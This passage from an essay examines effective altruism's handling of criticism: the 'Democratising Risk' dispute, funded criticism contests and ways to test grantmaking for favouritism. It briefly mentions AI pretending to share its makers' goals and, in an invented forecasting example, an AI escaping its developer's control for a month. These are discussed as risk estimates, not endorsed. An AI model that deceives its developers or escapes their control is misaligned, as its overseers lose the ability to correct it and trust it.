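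Cremer wrote that she and Kemp had "lost sleep, time, friends, collaborators, and mentors" through disagreements over whether to publish, whether EA funders would turn against them and their institutions, and whether the authors they criticised would be upset. Some reviewers told them that the community was already diverse and welcomed criticism. According to Cremer, the same people, often senior scholars, then tried to prevent publication, largely because they feared offending important funders. They said in private that criticising central figures in EA could cost people funding from sources such as Open Philanthropy.

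Other readers thanked the authors privately but said they wouldn't have dared to write the paper themselves. Some who agreed with it asked Cremer not to connect their names with it. She also praised the many effective altruists who had judged the arguments on their merits and helped improve them.

Her accusation is serious but narrower than people might remember. She didn't say that any funder had threatened anyone, asked for changes or known about the drafts, or that she or Kemp had lost a grant or a job. She didn't name the senior scholars or explain how they had tried to stop the paper. She wrote "We don't know" about whether their fears over funding were justified.

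Her evidence is therefore first-hand about what colleagues told her, but only secondhand about funders. One of her inferences is also weak. She wrote that the best predictor of a hostile review was how strongly the reviewer identified with EA. But people who identify with EA are also more likely to accept the ideas the paper attacked, so their hostility could have come from disagreement rather than loyalty. To separate loyalty from disagreement, someone could send comparable reviewers two versions of a paper with the same methods but opposite conclusions.

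### The funders' replies

William MacAskill apologised for what the authors had gone through. He said he was excited to fund detailed critical work on EA and longtermism, invited people to email him, and promised to try to consider their suggestions by the end of January.

Other grantmakers also responded. One was apparently Nick Beckstead, who had joined Open Philanthropy in 2014 and was about to run FTX's foundation. He wrote that such criticism wouldn't count as a "black mark" against the authors or their institutions in his funding decisions. Someone replying on behalf of Open Philanthropy said that whoever had told the authors that funders would be upset "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy". The head of EA Funds, which makes smaller grants, said it was interested in paying for critiques. Another person who recommended grants said the paper had led him to question some of his assumptions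 and that he would count well-argued criticism of orthodoxy strongly in an applicant's favour.

A funder who did punish critics would probably say the same, so these statements are weak evidence about how funders behaved before. They could still change how funders behave later, because a critic who lost a grant could quote them. But they may not reassure a junior researcher who worries that a funder will sincerely judge her work bad partly because it is unwelcome.

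A commenter who was about to start a job at Open Philanthropy found it "inconceivable" that FHI would lose its funding over a single paper. He noted that Open Philanthropy had funded FHI repeatedly, along with dozens of other AI organisations whose staff had surely disagreed with the funder at some point. He is probably right about FHI. Cutting off an institute with dozens of researchers would have been conspicuous and hurt work that Open Philanthropy valued. A funder could much more easily turn down one early-career critic without outsiders ever knowing why.

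### The objections to quality

In one of the most popular critical comments, an account called Rubi thought that the paper covered too much and often made claims without arguing for them. Rubi's main example was *differential technological development*, the idea of speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. Cremer and Kemp wrote that it was "unclear" why this would work better than bans, but they didn't present its supporters' case. They had also said little about how a democratic process could represent future generations. Rubi asked whether the threat to Cremer and Kemp's funding was "real or imagined", and how people had tried to prevent publication.

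Cremer replied that the paper listed open questions without trying to settle them, and that nobody demanded that the field's orthodox papers answer every objection. Her reply didn't answer Rubi's questions about the pressure.

Other objections were specific enough to check. Cremer and Kemp wrote that Bostrom's paper on doomsday technologies "argues for the need for" extreme surveillance. One commenter pointed out that Bostrom made this need conditional on a hypothesis about technology that he wasn't sure was true, and that he discussed the dangers of surveillance at length. Cremer answered that Bostrom had published in a policy journal, with a box of policy implications, and that what mattered was how readers would take it. That is a fair criticism of how Bostrom presented the idea, but "Democratising Risk" should still have described his argument accurately.

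Another commenter examined the claim that democracies make war less likely. The research cited for it is about wars between democracies, while studies of whether democracies are more peaceful in general have mixed results. The same commenter thought the paper's only detailed example of countries giving up a technology, weather modification, was weak because the technology had never worked well.

These mistakes make it more plausible that a competent reviewer could have advised against publication without thinking about money. Cremer said that Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a senior figure at Kemp's centre, had called a draft polemical. When another commenter in the thread hinted that he was behind the Rubi account, he denied it. His only comment on the paper was that he hadn't read the current version and imagined it was much better than the draft he had seen.

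Émile Torres, a prominent opponent of longtermism, later disclosed having co-written an earlier version of "Democratising Risk", and a commenter suggested that this might explain the hostile reception. Cremer said that she had joined when Torres and Kemp had a very early draft, that the collaboration with Torres had ended over tone and content, and that the reviewers she complained about hadn't known of it. If so, their hostility had another cause. She acknowledged that she had also worried that readers would dismiss the arguments if Torres's name was on them.

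A separate dispute in the thread shows how easily people can mistake disagreement for indifference. Michael Plant, who studies happiness, said he had urged GiveWell since 2015 to take mental health more seriously. Its staff had given vague objections that seemed to change each time, and he thought they considered him a crank. A researcher at Open Philanthropy replied that he had investigated the evidence on happiness in 2015 and found much of it poor, but had published only some notes from conversations. He couldn't speak for GiveWell, but if he had written up his objections, Plant would have known at least one funder's reasons much earlier.

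### Threats, fear and harsh reviews

The most important distinction here is between *funder pressure*, in which a donor or someone acting for it tries to influence what people publish, and *anticipated displeasure*, in which people restrain themselves or each other because they guess that a donor would object. Either can cause a chilling effect. The table compares what we would expect to see from each with what we would expect if the reviewers simply thought the paper was bad.

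| Observation | Funder pressure | Anticipated displeasure | Ordinary harsh review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of warnings about money | The funder or its representative | Colleagues, who may be guessing | Nobody raises the subject |
| What reviewers ask for | Withdrawal or favourable changes, even if the arguments are good | Withdrawal or gentler treatment of influential people | Better arguments, a narrower scope or withdrawal on grounds of quality |
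| Funders' reaction to the complaint | Denial or silence | Surprise and reassurance | Confusion, since money played no part |
| Later grants and jobs | Losses that quality can't explain | No unusual losses | Losses only if the author's work is generally poor |
| Other potential critics | Some have received warnings too | Many keep quiet, including some whom funders would have welcomed | They speak if they think they have a good argument |

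The explanation that best fits Cremer's account is that people expected the paper to displease funders. The warnings about money came from colleagues, the funders she worried about offered reassurance, and other people were afraid to be associated with the paper. An ordinary harsh reviewer has no reason to mention Open Philanthropy. However, nearly all of this evidence comes from Cremer, who was upset and had a side in the dispute, and the senior scholars haven't given their version. They might say they criticised a weak paper and mentioned funding as friendly advice.

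Reviewers could also have had both motives. A scholar who thinks a paper is careless may reasonably fear that it will embarrass the institute, and may then describe this as a fear of offending funders. In the thread, Cremer mentioned being told that the paper would damage an institution, which could mean damage to its reputation, its income or both.

If Cremer's account is right, the senior scholars acted as Janis's mindguards, so the episode is some evidence of groupthink. It is poor evidence of cognitive capture, because a captured scholar would have thought the paper was wrong, and at least some of these scholars seem to have worried instead about what other people would think of it. The result for readers could be the same, because if frightened colleagues had stopped the paper, it would have gone unpublished whether or not any donor objected to it.

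Some people defending funders in the thread made the fear more understandable. Rubi argued that funders have both a right and a responsibility to limit the reach of harmful wrong arguments, but stressed that this was a general point and not a call to defund Cremer or Kemp. Several commenters objected strongly, and one said that if such opinions were common, the post's claims would be more believable. An anonymous critic claimed that open disagreement would probably ruin their chances of a job or grant in EA, but none of these comments shows that a funder had punished anyone.

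### What happened next

In the later comment about Torres, Cremer wrote that effective altruists had "so far been kind" to her since publication and seemed to care very much about hearing all arguments. But she found it unpleasant that people kept questioning her motives.

Kemp was still at CSER in March 2023, according to the author list in Beard, Cooke and colleagues (2023), *Exploring Futures for the Science of Global Risk*. His co-authors included someone from Effective Giving, an organisation that advises donors, so "Democratising Risk" evidently hadn't stopped others from working with him. Cremer and Kemp (2024) republished the paper as a chapter of *An Anthology of Global Risk*, which also contains chapters co-written by Torres and by Ó hÉigeartaigh. They hadn't softened it much, and the chapter's summary says that the techno-utopian approach suits elites who are themselves adding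 to existential risk.

The institutes' finances are a less useful test of how donors reacted to Cremer. The commenter who was about to join Open Philanthropy couldn't find CSER in its grants database, so Open Philanthropy apparently had no grant to withdraw, and a later refusal to fund CSER could have continued an old policy. According to FHI, Oxford's philosophy faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020, and the university closed it in April 2024. A drop in FHI's grants after 2021 would be weak evidence of donors' reaction because these troubles could also explain it.

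Suppose, though, that a similar institute kept its grants after publishing such a paper. As an invented example, say grants continue 30% of the time when donors retaliate against critics and 90% of the time when they don't. The likelihood ratio for retaliation is then 0.30 ÷ 0.90, or about 0.33, so someone who started with a 20% suspicion should lower it to about 8%. But the continued grants would not be evidence either way about a chilling effect. If scholars had feared a donor who never meant to punish anyone, the grants would continue 90% of the time, the same as if nobody had been afraid, so the likelihood ratio for a chilling effect is 1.

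People can be afraid of something that never happens. Hearing that grants continued might make them less afraid in future, but it can't bring back papers they have already abandoned.

The funders' promises of tolerance evidently didn't reassure every critic, since "Doing EA Better" still appeared anonymously in January 2023, more than a year later. By then, one of those promises had lost its value because FTX and its foundation had collapsed.

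That same month Cremer published an essay in Vox, *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023), about the movement's failure to examine power. She called for a humbler and more decentralised movement. She had said on a podcast in May 2022, six months before the collapse, that EA had a "great hunger for and blindness to power". That was a warning about the right kind of problem, though she didn't predict fraud and admitted that she had known nothing of Sam Bankman-Fried's risky bets. In a forum discussion of the essay, Griffes (2023), *[Link] How effective altruists ignored risk*, a commenter thought she had raised some very legitimate concerns and hoped she wouldn't give up on the community altogether.

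Her forum post had proposed much more radical reforms than the paper. She wanted to break up big funding bodies, reduce EA's dependence on technology billionaires, let people at the bottom influence where money goes, make funding decisions transparent, protect whistleblowers and pay for critical work. Funders most readily embraced paying for critical work, which required them to give up the least power, and in 2022 effective altruists held a contest with prizes for criticism. AI safety still got most of its money from Coefficient in 2025, and the new whistleblower laws don't cover grantees.

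The field has changed a great deal on one of the paper's main complaints. Cremer and Kemp had asked why scholars who feared a technology so rarely proposed stopping it. A commenter said at the time that they had regularly seen proposals within the community to stop or regulate AI, and another asked whether any of them were public. People had once mostly discussed slowing AI development in private, but by 2026 the idea was respectable enough that many lab employees and the head of Anthropic were publicly asking for it. Faster progress in AI and the attack on Hugging Face probably did far more to cause this change than the 2021 paper.

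## Criticism contests, prizes and paid critics

Cremer's post about "Democratising Risk" asked funders to pay for critical work, and within three months some effective altruists announced a contest that would do so. Two more contests, both about AI, had followed by March 2023. The smallest of the three offered $100,000 in total, and the largest single prize in any of them was $1.5 million.

Offering a prize for criticism is weak evidence that a field is open to it, because a field accused of punishing its critics might do the same to look better. We learn much more from what the winners criticized and whether anyone acted differently afterwards.

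### Longino's four conditions

The philosopher Helen Longino has tried to work out what kind of criticism a community needs before its agreement deserves to count as knowledge. She starts from the fact that data can't settle which theory is right without background assumptions. For example, a correlation between a hormone and a behaviour suggests that the hormone causes the behaviour only if we assume that hormones drive behaviour and don't merely accompany it. Scientists rarely state these assumptions and often don't notice them, so they need critics who don't share them.

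Longino's *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science* (1996) sets out four conditions. A community needs recognised venues for criticism. It needs public standards that critics can appeal to and that let it ignore complaints irrelevant to its aims. Its members need equal intellectual authority, so that agreement comes from argument and not from money, political power or the exclusion of dissenters. (Longino doesn't mean that a beginner's opinion should count as much as an expert's on every question.) Finally, it needs *uptake*, meaning that its beliefs change over time in response to criticism. If the community gives away money, we should also see uptake in its plans and spending.

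Uptake is the hardest of the four to fake. Anyone can open a forum or publish standards, but a grantmaker that moves $5 million because of a critic has given something up. (It could still credit the critic with a change it had already planned, so it helps to check the dates.)

A community that is right shouldn't change much, however good its critics are. Longino, in *How Values Can Be Good for Science*, partly allows for this. She argues that when a critic shows an assumption lacks firm support, people should be less confident in it but needn't drop it. She also warns that assumptions everyone in a community shares can survive even excellent internal criticism, and may come out stronger. Her remedy is criticism from other communities, a demanding standard for a contest whose judges and entrants mostly belong to one movement.

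### The contest that FTX paid for

*Announcing a contest* (Vaintrob, Moorhouse and Monrad, 2022) offered $100,000 for critical writing about any part of effective altruism. Anyone could enter, including anonymously. Judges would mainly consider how much an entry had changed their minds about something important, but also qualities such as novelty, focus and a practical recommendation. The organizers said they might award another $100,000 for work likely to cause a "very significant course adjustment", but they never did.

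At least ten of the thirteen original judges worked for, or sat on the board of, an organisation in or close to the movement. One was Zachary Robinson, then chief of staff at Open Philanthropy. Judges could withdraw from judging entries about their own employers, and no judge had a veto.

The panel awarded $120,000 to 31 of the 341 entries. Alex Bates, who described himself as a relative outsider, won the largest award, $25,000, for rebuilding GiveWell's model of how much good its charities do and criticising the model's treatment of uncertainty. Jennifer Lin won $20,000 for reviewing Ajeya Cotra's influential forecast of when AI will match human abilities. The forecast compares the computing power of AI systems with that of brains and of evolution. The philosopher Lukas Gloor also won $20,000, for an alternative to the usual theories about how much we owe to people who don't exist yet.

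FTX's foundation paid for the contest. In one entry, a writer using the pseudonym Sven Rone argued that effective altruists had come to rely on money from FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, without recognising the conflict of interest. The writer pointed to his favourable coverage from 80,000 Hours, the movement's careers advice charity. This seems to be the pseudonymous essay that "Doing EA Better" later mentioned. The essay won no prize, and FTX collapsed within two months.

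Passing over Rone's essay looks bad even without hindsight, because the judges knew where the prize money came from. Admittedly, with 341 entries they were bound to pass over something that would later look prophetic, and Rone had warned about conflicts of interest, not fraud. One judge did later list the essay among entries that deserved attention, but said they had hesitated to include it and disagreed with some of its claims.

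### Two contests about AI

In September 2022 FTX's foundation, the Future Fund, offered much larger prizes to anyone who could change its estimates about artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined AGI roughly as AI that could do any human job for $25 an hour or less. The estimates were the personal betting odds of Nick Beckstead, who ran the fund.

| Claim | Estimate | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
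|---|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives by 2043 | 20% | 10% | 45% |
| AGI arrives by 2100 | 60% | 30% | None |
| If AGI arrives by 2070, humanity loses control of it and suffers an existential catastrophe | 15% | 7% | 35% |

An analysis that moved an estimate to either threshold would win $500,000, and one that moved it further could win more. The terms, if anything, slightly favoured sceptics, who had to divide the odds of catastrophe by about 2.3 to get from 15% to 7%, while someone more worried than Beckstead had to multiply them by about 3 to reach 35%.

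The fund admitted that entrants might not trust people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI to recognise that the spending had been a mistake. So it arranged for a panel of superforecasters, chosen by an outside company, to review some of the most popular entries and identify any that deserved a prize but hadn't won one. This was the best safeguard in any of the three contests, but it was never tested because FTX went bankrupt before the December deadline. The fund's staff resigned, and Beckstead wrote that it was now "very unlikely" anyone would get paid.

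Even this contest left out important kinds of criticism. The fund had said it might be right about AI in general but working on the wrong parts of the problem. A commenter pointed out that the contest offered no prize for proving this, or for proving that another cause deserved the money more. The fund replied that it had started with questions it could judge relatively cleanly.

Open Philanthropy then announced a smaller contest of its own, partly so that people who had begun entries for the Future Fund wouldn't have wasted their work. *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023) offered $225,000 for essays on two questions: how likely AGI was by 2043, and how likely it was to cause a catastrophe if it arrived by 2070. The judges all worked for Open Philanthropy, which kept their names secret so that nobody could write to please them. It did disclose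 that their estimates ranged from about 10% to 45% for AGI by 2043, and from about 5% to 50% for such a catastrophe.

The philosopher David Thorstad objected to the choice of judges. He said that a foundation offering a scientific prize would ordinarily give its own staff one or two seats on the panel and fill the rest with respected outsiders. He added that social scientists generally expect like-minded groups to become more extreme when they deliberate by themselves. Jason Schukraft, one of the organisers, shared the worry about groupthink and said that Open Philanthropy had considered outside judges. It decided against them because the contest was supposed to change its own thinking, and an outsider would find it harder to tell whether an essay had done so.

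Another commenter defended this by supposing that the panel included a social conservative. An essay might win by appealing to her with arguments that Open Philanthropy found worthless, and Open Philanthropy would then learn nothing from the prize. Thorstad replied that the aim should be to find good arguments, not just arguments that Open Philanthropy was already inclined to like.

They were describing different contests. Only Open Philanthropy's staff could report that they had changed their minds, so they had to help judge. But if they wrongly dismissed a good essay, they would never find out. The Future Fund dealt with both problems by having insiders judge first and outsiders then look for what the insiders had missed.

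### What the winners disputed

A critic can dispute a number, the method behind it, a premise of the whole argument, or the sponsor's right to so much influence. The table sorts the ten largest awards of 2022 and all six from 2023 by what each entry mainly disputed. A few entries could reasonably go in a different row.

| Mainly disputed | 2022 contest | 2023 contest |
|---|---|---|
| A number | 1 entry, $5,000 | 1 entry, $50,000 |
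| A method, or how well an organisation did its job | 5 entries, $60,000 | 2 entries, $62,500 |
| A premise | 4 entries, $35,000 | 3 entries, $112,500 |
| The sponsor's power | None | None |

Winners of the 2022 contest made serious criticisms of powerful organisations. Nuño Sempere estimated that Open Philanthropy's $200 million of grants for criminal justice reform had done less good than its grants for global health. Other winners criticised the Centre for Effective Altruism, which was helping to run the contest, for understaffing its projects and rarely evaluating them.

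Nearly all the winners of the 2023 contest gave reasons to worry less about AI. Schukraft and the other judges chose them from 135 entries (*Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*). Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow argued that investors who expected AI either to transform the economy or to kill everyone would save less, which would push long-term interest rates well above where they were. David Wheaton estimated a chance of under 1% that an AI would by default pretend to share its makers' goals. Quintin Pope argued against a popular analogy between training an AI and human evolution, which some people use to predict that AI's abilities will suddenly outrun any control over its goals. Bates won again, this time for criticising how forecasters of AI risk handle uncertainty.

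If those arguments had fully persuaded Open Philanthropy, much of its AI programme would have made no sense. So the contests paid for some fundamental criticism.

The bottom row is empty partly because of the rules. Both 2023 questions asked for a probability, so an essay arguing that one couple had too much influence over AI safety wouldn't have been eligible. The 2022 contest had no such limit, and Jan Kulveit won $1,000, the smallest prize, for a list of ways money can make things worse. The judges complained that his examples were mostly hypothetical, whereas Rone's essay had a real one.

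### What changed afterwards

The criticism that was most clearly taken up won one of the smallest prizes in 2022, $1,000, and had nothing to do with AI. Joel McGuire, Samuel Dupret and Michael Plant argued that GiveWell had overestimated the benefits of treating children for intestinal worms because it hadn't sufficiently accounted for those benefits fading over time. (Plant is the researcher who had felt that GiveWell's staff considered him a crank.) A GiveWell researcher agreed that accounting for this would make the treatment look less cost-effective, and said that doing so earlier would have redirected $2 million to $8 million in grants. GiveWell also opened its own contest for criticism of its estimates.

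GiveWell publishes its calculations, so a critic can find a mistake in a spreadsheet cell and work out its effect. Beliefs about AI are harder to check this way. One judge in the 2022 contest wrote that Lin's review had made them less convinced by part of Cotra's forecast, but this shows uptake by only one person.

When a commenter asked how the 2023 contest had changed Open Philanthropy's views, an organiser replied that its employees disagreed and that he wouldn't interpret the winning entries as having moved the judges "a ton". Another commenter asked which essays had changed which judge's estimate, and how. The announcement of the winners didn't include this. Open Philanthropy had published its judges' estimates from before the contest, so publishing the same ranges again afterwards would have shown how far they had moved.

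A third commenter was upset for the opposite reason. He thought that giving prizes to six sceptics made Open Philanthropy look less worried about AI just when the problem had become urgent, and he wanted the announcement to open by saying how worried it still was. Paying critics can evidently annoy a funder's own side, so the contest had a downside for Open Philanthropy beyond the money it spent.

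Coefficient, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave about $400 million to AI safety in 2025. This doesn't prove that it ignored the winning essays, because AI had advanced quickly in the meantime, and someone who took them seriously in 2023 could reasonably have become more worried since. But without a record of what the judges concluded, outsiders can't tell whether Coefficient considered the criticism and rejected it, or paid for it and then ignored it.

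Good Ventures' official record of the payment, *AI Worldviews Contest Winners* (2023), lists the $225,000 under potential risks from advanced AI. Totals for spending on AI risk therefore include some money paid to people who think others exaggerate the risk.

### Paying opponents to work together

Alongside the contest, Open Philanthropy awarded $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) for its 2022 tournament, in which superforecasters put the risk of human extinction from AI far below the experts' estimates. Schukraft called the results "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview". Open Philanthropy hadn't funded the tournament, but in December 2022, two months after the tournament ended, it had recommended $6.3 million in grants for FRI's research over the next three years.

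Open Philanthropy awarded a prize for an FRI result that made Open Philanthropy's main worry look exaggerated. This is some of the best evidence in the funder's favour. By contrast, when the cardiologist Roger Winkle found signs that heart drugs were dangerous, the drugs' makers cancelled his contracts. Open Philanthropy's larger grants to FRI are weaker evidence, because it recommended them before FRI had written up the tournament. Renewing FRI's funding after several years of unwelcome findings would be more convincing.

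In March 2023 Schukraft also mentioned a project to bring together people who disagreed about AI risk in an *adversarial collaboration*. His description fits FRI's later study of 11 worried people and 11 sceptics. In this method, opponents agree beforehand on what to investigate and which results would count against each of them, then publish the findings together. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted it as an alternative to the hostile replies academics write to each other's papers. The method suits disputes over a sponsor's beliefs better than a contest does, because the sponsor doesn't choose the winner.

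The participants look for a *crux*, a question whose answer would bring their opinions closer together. In this invented example, two people who disagree about the chance of an AI catastrophe consider whether an AI will, by 2030, escape its developer's control and stay free for a month.

| | Worried person | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an AI escapes for a month | 50% | 2% |
| Chance of catastrophe if it does | 35% | 30% |
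| Chance of catastrophe if it doesn't | 5% | 0.4% |
| Chance of catastrophe overall | 20% | 1% |

The bottom row follows from the others. For the worried person,

0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 5% = 20%

They are now 19 percentage points apart. By 2030 they should be only about 5 points apart whether or not an escape happens, because they nearly agree on how likely a catastrophe would be in each case. They can also write these numbers down in advance, which makes it embarrassing to invent an excuse later.

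FRI's participants, by contrast, had few short-term questions to disagree about because both sides mostly expected the same things from AI over the next few years.

Adversarial collaborations have a selection problem too. Someone has to choose the sceptics, and the format suits people willing to state a probability. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think nobody has a sound basis for such estimates, so they would reject the first question.

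More recent funding gives a mixed impression. In October 2026 Coefficient renewed its support for Epoch AI, whose staff disagree about whether faster AI progress would be good. It also funds Transformer, which published the complaint that AI safety is too insular. Both grants support people who may embarrass the field, but neither organization exists to argue that the danger is imaginary. Offering long-term support, on the terms Redwood or METR gets, to researchers who do argue this would be a stronger sign of openness than another prize.

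### Criticism on the sponsor's terms

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz criticized the 2022 contest in his own entry, *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest*. He listed 21 assumptions he thought effective altruists made and said he disagreed outright with most of them. He argued that effective altruists wanted criticism of their tactics, and usually of their strategy, but treated criticism of their basic framework as a mistake.

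Mowshowitz based this on the wording of the rules. The organisers said they wanted to reward work that changed their minds, but then listed virtues to look for, including being constructive. He asked why they needed the list, since a judge can notice whether she has changed her mind. He also pointed out that they used most of their explanation of "critical" to reassure entrants that they didn't have to disagree with anything. He thought readers would take the hint and soften their criticism.

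This interpretation puts a lot of weight on a few sentences. Vaintrob and colleagues had a decent reason for that reassurance, because checking a famous calculation and finding it correct is useful work, and a contest that paid only for faults would encourage people to invent them. They also said that entries didn't have to meet every criterion.

Still, other evidence supports part of his complaint. One judge speculated that the more an entry questioned the movement's foundations, the less likely it was to contain clear recommendations, since either task takes a lot of work. If so, a preference for practical advice would disadvantage deep criticism even if every judge was open-minded. A commenter later wrote that they had wanted to submit a fundamental critique but weren't sure it would be welcome, and had also found the task overwhelming. A left-leaning judge who basically agreed with Mowshowitz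 thought the contest most lacked well-informed ideological criticism.

The panel gave Mowshowitz $1,000 and noted that many of its members disagreed with him. He later called the post "largely a failed experiment" that had changed few minds, and said that its prize had in a sense proved its point. But he could also have said that winning nothing proved its point. Defenders who cite the prize as proof of openness have the same problem if they would have accepted a loss as a fair verdict on a weak essay.

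Michael Nielsen, a scientist and writer who won $5,000, named a related habit "EA judo". Someone responds to a valid criticism of effective altruism by saying that it will help effective altruists do more good, and that the critic has therefore made the case for effective altruism. A contest makes this very easy, because the organisers can thank the critic, pay the prize and present the criticism as another reason to trust them.

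Paying for criticism was also the cheapest reform on Cremer's list. Open Philanthropy's contest and its prize for FRI together cost $300,000, less than a thousandth of what Coefficient gave to AI safety in 2025. A donor can easily afford $300,000 without intending to change, though the amount of prize money doesn't determine the quality of the criticism.

The best reply is that few fields pay outsiders to criticize them. Software companies pay people who find security flaws, but most academic disciplines would not consider offering $50,000 for an essay against their central claim. A closed-minded funder could have looked open for less money, and without publishing its own probabilities or praising the strongest evidence against them.

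Universities do, however, pay critics through tenure. A tenured professor can spend thirty years attacking the leaders of her discipline and keep her salary, whether or not they find her criticism constructive. Most people at AI safety nonprofits have no such protection. A prize pays them once, after the work is done, and only if the judges like it, which is little help to someone who fears losing next year's grant.

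Critics can also miss earlier answers to their objections. *What I learned from the criticism contest*, by a judge who read 170 of the entries, reports dozens of new points but says that most people made the same ones, some of which dated back to 2011. The judge saw three possible explanations: effective altruists had ignored valid complaints for a decade, critics had not read the earlier answers, or there are only a few natural objections to make. He and others planned a public "EA Bug Tracker" to keep valid criticisms visible and help find out which explanation was right.

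### A checklist for a credible scheme

Anyone assessing a future contest, or designing one, could look for the following:

- Outsiders choose some of the judges, and at least one judge is a known opponent of the sponsor. Nielsen suggested a second panel made up entirely of people strongly opposed to effective altruism. If the two panels chose very different winners, the sponsor would learn something about its own taste.
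- The questions allow people to criticise the sponsor's power, choice of projects and sources of money as well as its forecasts.
- People who criticise the funder do as well as equally good critics of other targets, both in the contest and in later applications for grants. An outsider would need the list of unsuccessful applicants to check this.
- The sponsor sets the money aside before entries open, so that a bankruptcy or a change of heart can't cancel the prizes.
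- Somebody with the authority to act promises to answer each winner in writing by a fixed date. The 2022 organisers tried a version of this with a confidential entry by Sempere, whom they encouraged to publish it if the organisation he had criticised didn't address his main claims within 12 months.
- The sponsor publishes its estimates and spending plans before and after, and keeps a public record of what it changed, what it rejected and why. An entry saying "we read this and changed nothing" should count in its favour if the reasons are good.

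## Testing grants and appointments for favouritism

Most AI safety funding is given as ordinary grants, not prizes, and the people who choose the recipients often know the applicants. In a field this small, even a scrupulous grantmaker would fund many friends, so a single grant to a friend is very weak evidence of favouritism.

A grantmaker may favour a proposal because she likes the applicant. She may also know things about him that the application form doesn't show, such as whether he finishes what he starts. Both can be true of the same grant, so barring friends from deciding on each other's grants can remove useful knowledge along with the bias. Researchers have tried to measure both the bias and the knowledge in medical science, where funders keep the scores that reviewers give proposals.

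### What happens when reviewers know the applicants

In 1995 the Swedish Medical Research Council had 114 applicants for 20 postdoctoral fellowships. Two scientists, Christine Wennerås and Agnes Wold, asked to see how the reviewers had scored them. The council refused, and a court overruled it. In *Nepotism and sexism in peer-review* (Wennerås and Wold, 1997), they compared the scores for scientific competence, which ran from 0 to 4, with each applicant's publications. Leaving out some smaller factors, their best model was

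competence score = 2.09 + 0.0033 × impact points + 0.21 (if male) + 0.22 (if affiliated with a reviewer)

A paper's impact points equalled the number of citations an average paper in the same journal received in a year. An applicant without ties needed about 67 more impact points (0.22 / 0.0033) than an affiliated applicant of the same sex to get the same score. That is roughly three extra papers in *Nature* or *Science*, and the average applicant had 40 points in total.

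The council already barred reviewers from scoring people they were affiliated with, so the extra points came from the other committee members, who apparently gave their colleague's associates the benefit of the doubt. A reviewer's recusal therefore does not rule out favouritism.

The study was small, though. Only about one applicant in eight, some 14 people, had a tie, and the 95% confidence interval for the bonus runs from 29 to 105 impact points. Journal prestige is also a crude measure of merit, so the committee may have known about strengths that the publication lists didn't show. The affiliated applicants had better publication records on average, so simply counting them among the winners would have exaggerated the bias.

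Sandstrom (2011) notes that a second Swedish study, from 2008, also found an advantage for applicants with a "friend" on the committee, and that both studies relied on reviewers to declare their own conflicts. If some reviewers hid a friendship, their friends ended up in the comparison group, and the true advantage was probably larger than the measured one.

The economist Danielle Li had far more data, from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and could measure reviewers' knowledge as well as their bias. In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), she found that reviewers were both better informed and more biased about projects in their own area. She counted a reviewer as related to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years, so her study is more about shared subjects than friendship.

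An earlier draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2013), explains how Li separated bias from knowledge in almost 100,000 applications. NIH committees have permanent members, who serve for four years, and temporary members, who are about as good at science but have less influence. Li compared applicants at the same meeting whose work had been cited by the same number of reviewers, but by different numbers of permanent members. According to the draft's online appendix, these applicants were of similar quality. To judge the rejected proposals, she counted citations to papers that the applicants published anyway, too soon for a grant to have helped.

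Each additional permanent member who worked in an applicant's area biased the committee in her favour, raising her chance of funding by 3.1%, as much as a quarter of a standard deviation of extra quality would have. But committees were also much better at telling good proposals from bad when a permanent member knew the area. Li estimated that treating these applicants like everybody else would have lowered the quality of the research NIH funded by 2% to 3%. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) reports that the published version puts the loss at around 3%. Li wrote there only that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the costs of bias, so insiders shouldn't overstate the finding.

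*The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (2016) mentions a blinded experiment in which reviewers were harsher on applicants whose work was closer to their own, so specialists don't always favour their own field. Li told Love, in *When the Experts Are Biased*, that researchers who expect a biased verdict may put less effort into their work and their applications. A study of submitted proposals leaves out anyone who didn't apply for that reason.

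Neither study directly settles much about AI safety, because citing a stranger's paper is a much weaker tie than sharing a house with someone. A reviewer who lives with an applicant presumably knows more about their character but also has more reason to judge them kindly, and nobody has measured which matters more for grants.

### How to run the test

An outsider who wants to check a funder for favouritism could work through these steps:

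1. List every decision of the same kind over a fixed period, including the rejections. A list of successful friends says nothing about the friends whom the funder turned down.
2. Define a connected party, for instance as a relative, housemate, recent colleague or fellow board member, and mark the connected applicants before looking at any results. Otherwise it is tempting to search hardest for ties behind the grants that went badly.
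3. Check who disclosed each tie, when they did so, and whether they took part in the decision. After the Swedish study, it is also worth asking whether the remaining decision-makers knew whose friend they were judging.
4. Compare connected applicants with unconnected ones of equal rated quality. The ratings should come from people who don't know about the ties, because the funder's own scores may already include the favour.
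5. Compare how the funded projects turned out.

The fourth step works only roughly. Pier (2018) found that reviewers couldn't distinguish excellent NIH applications, which had won funding in the first round, from good ones that had to be resubmitted. If experts can't rank proposals that finely, two applicants with equal ratings may differ quite a bit in merit.

The fifth step, an *outcome test*, avoids some of this trouble because it doesn't need anyone's opinion of the proposals. The economist Gary Becker suggested it for detecting discrimination by lenders. A fair funder who wants as many successes as possible should hold friends and strangers to the same standard, so the *marginal* projects, the weakest it is willing to fund, should succeed equally often in both groups. If 40% of marginal grants to friends succeed and 60% of marginal grants to strangers do, the funder held friends to a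 lower standard.

The word "marginal" matters a great deal. In this invented example, a funder has made 100 grants to each group.

| | Connected grants | Unconnected grants |
|---|---|---|
| Clear cases | 80 grants, 80% succeed | 80 grants, 70% succeed |
| Marginal cases | 20 grants, 40% succeed | 20 grants, 60% succeed |
| All grants | 72% succeed | 68% succeed |

The funder has favoured its friends, even though they succeed more often than strangers, 72% to 68%. If it had turned down ten of the friends it only just accepted and funded ten more strangers as promising as the last ones it accepted, it could have expected about two more successes.

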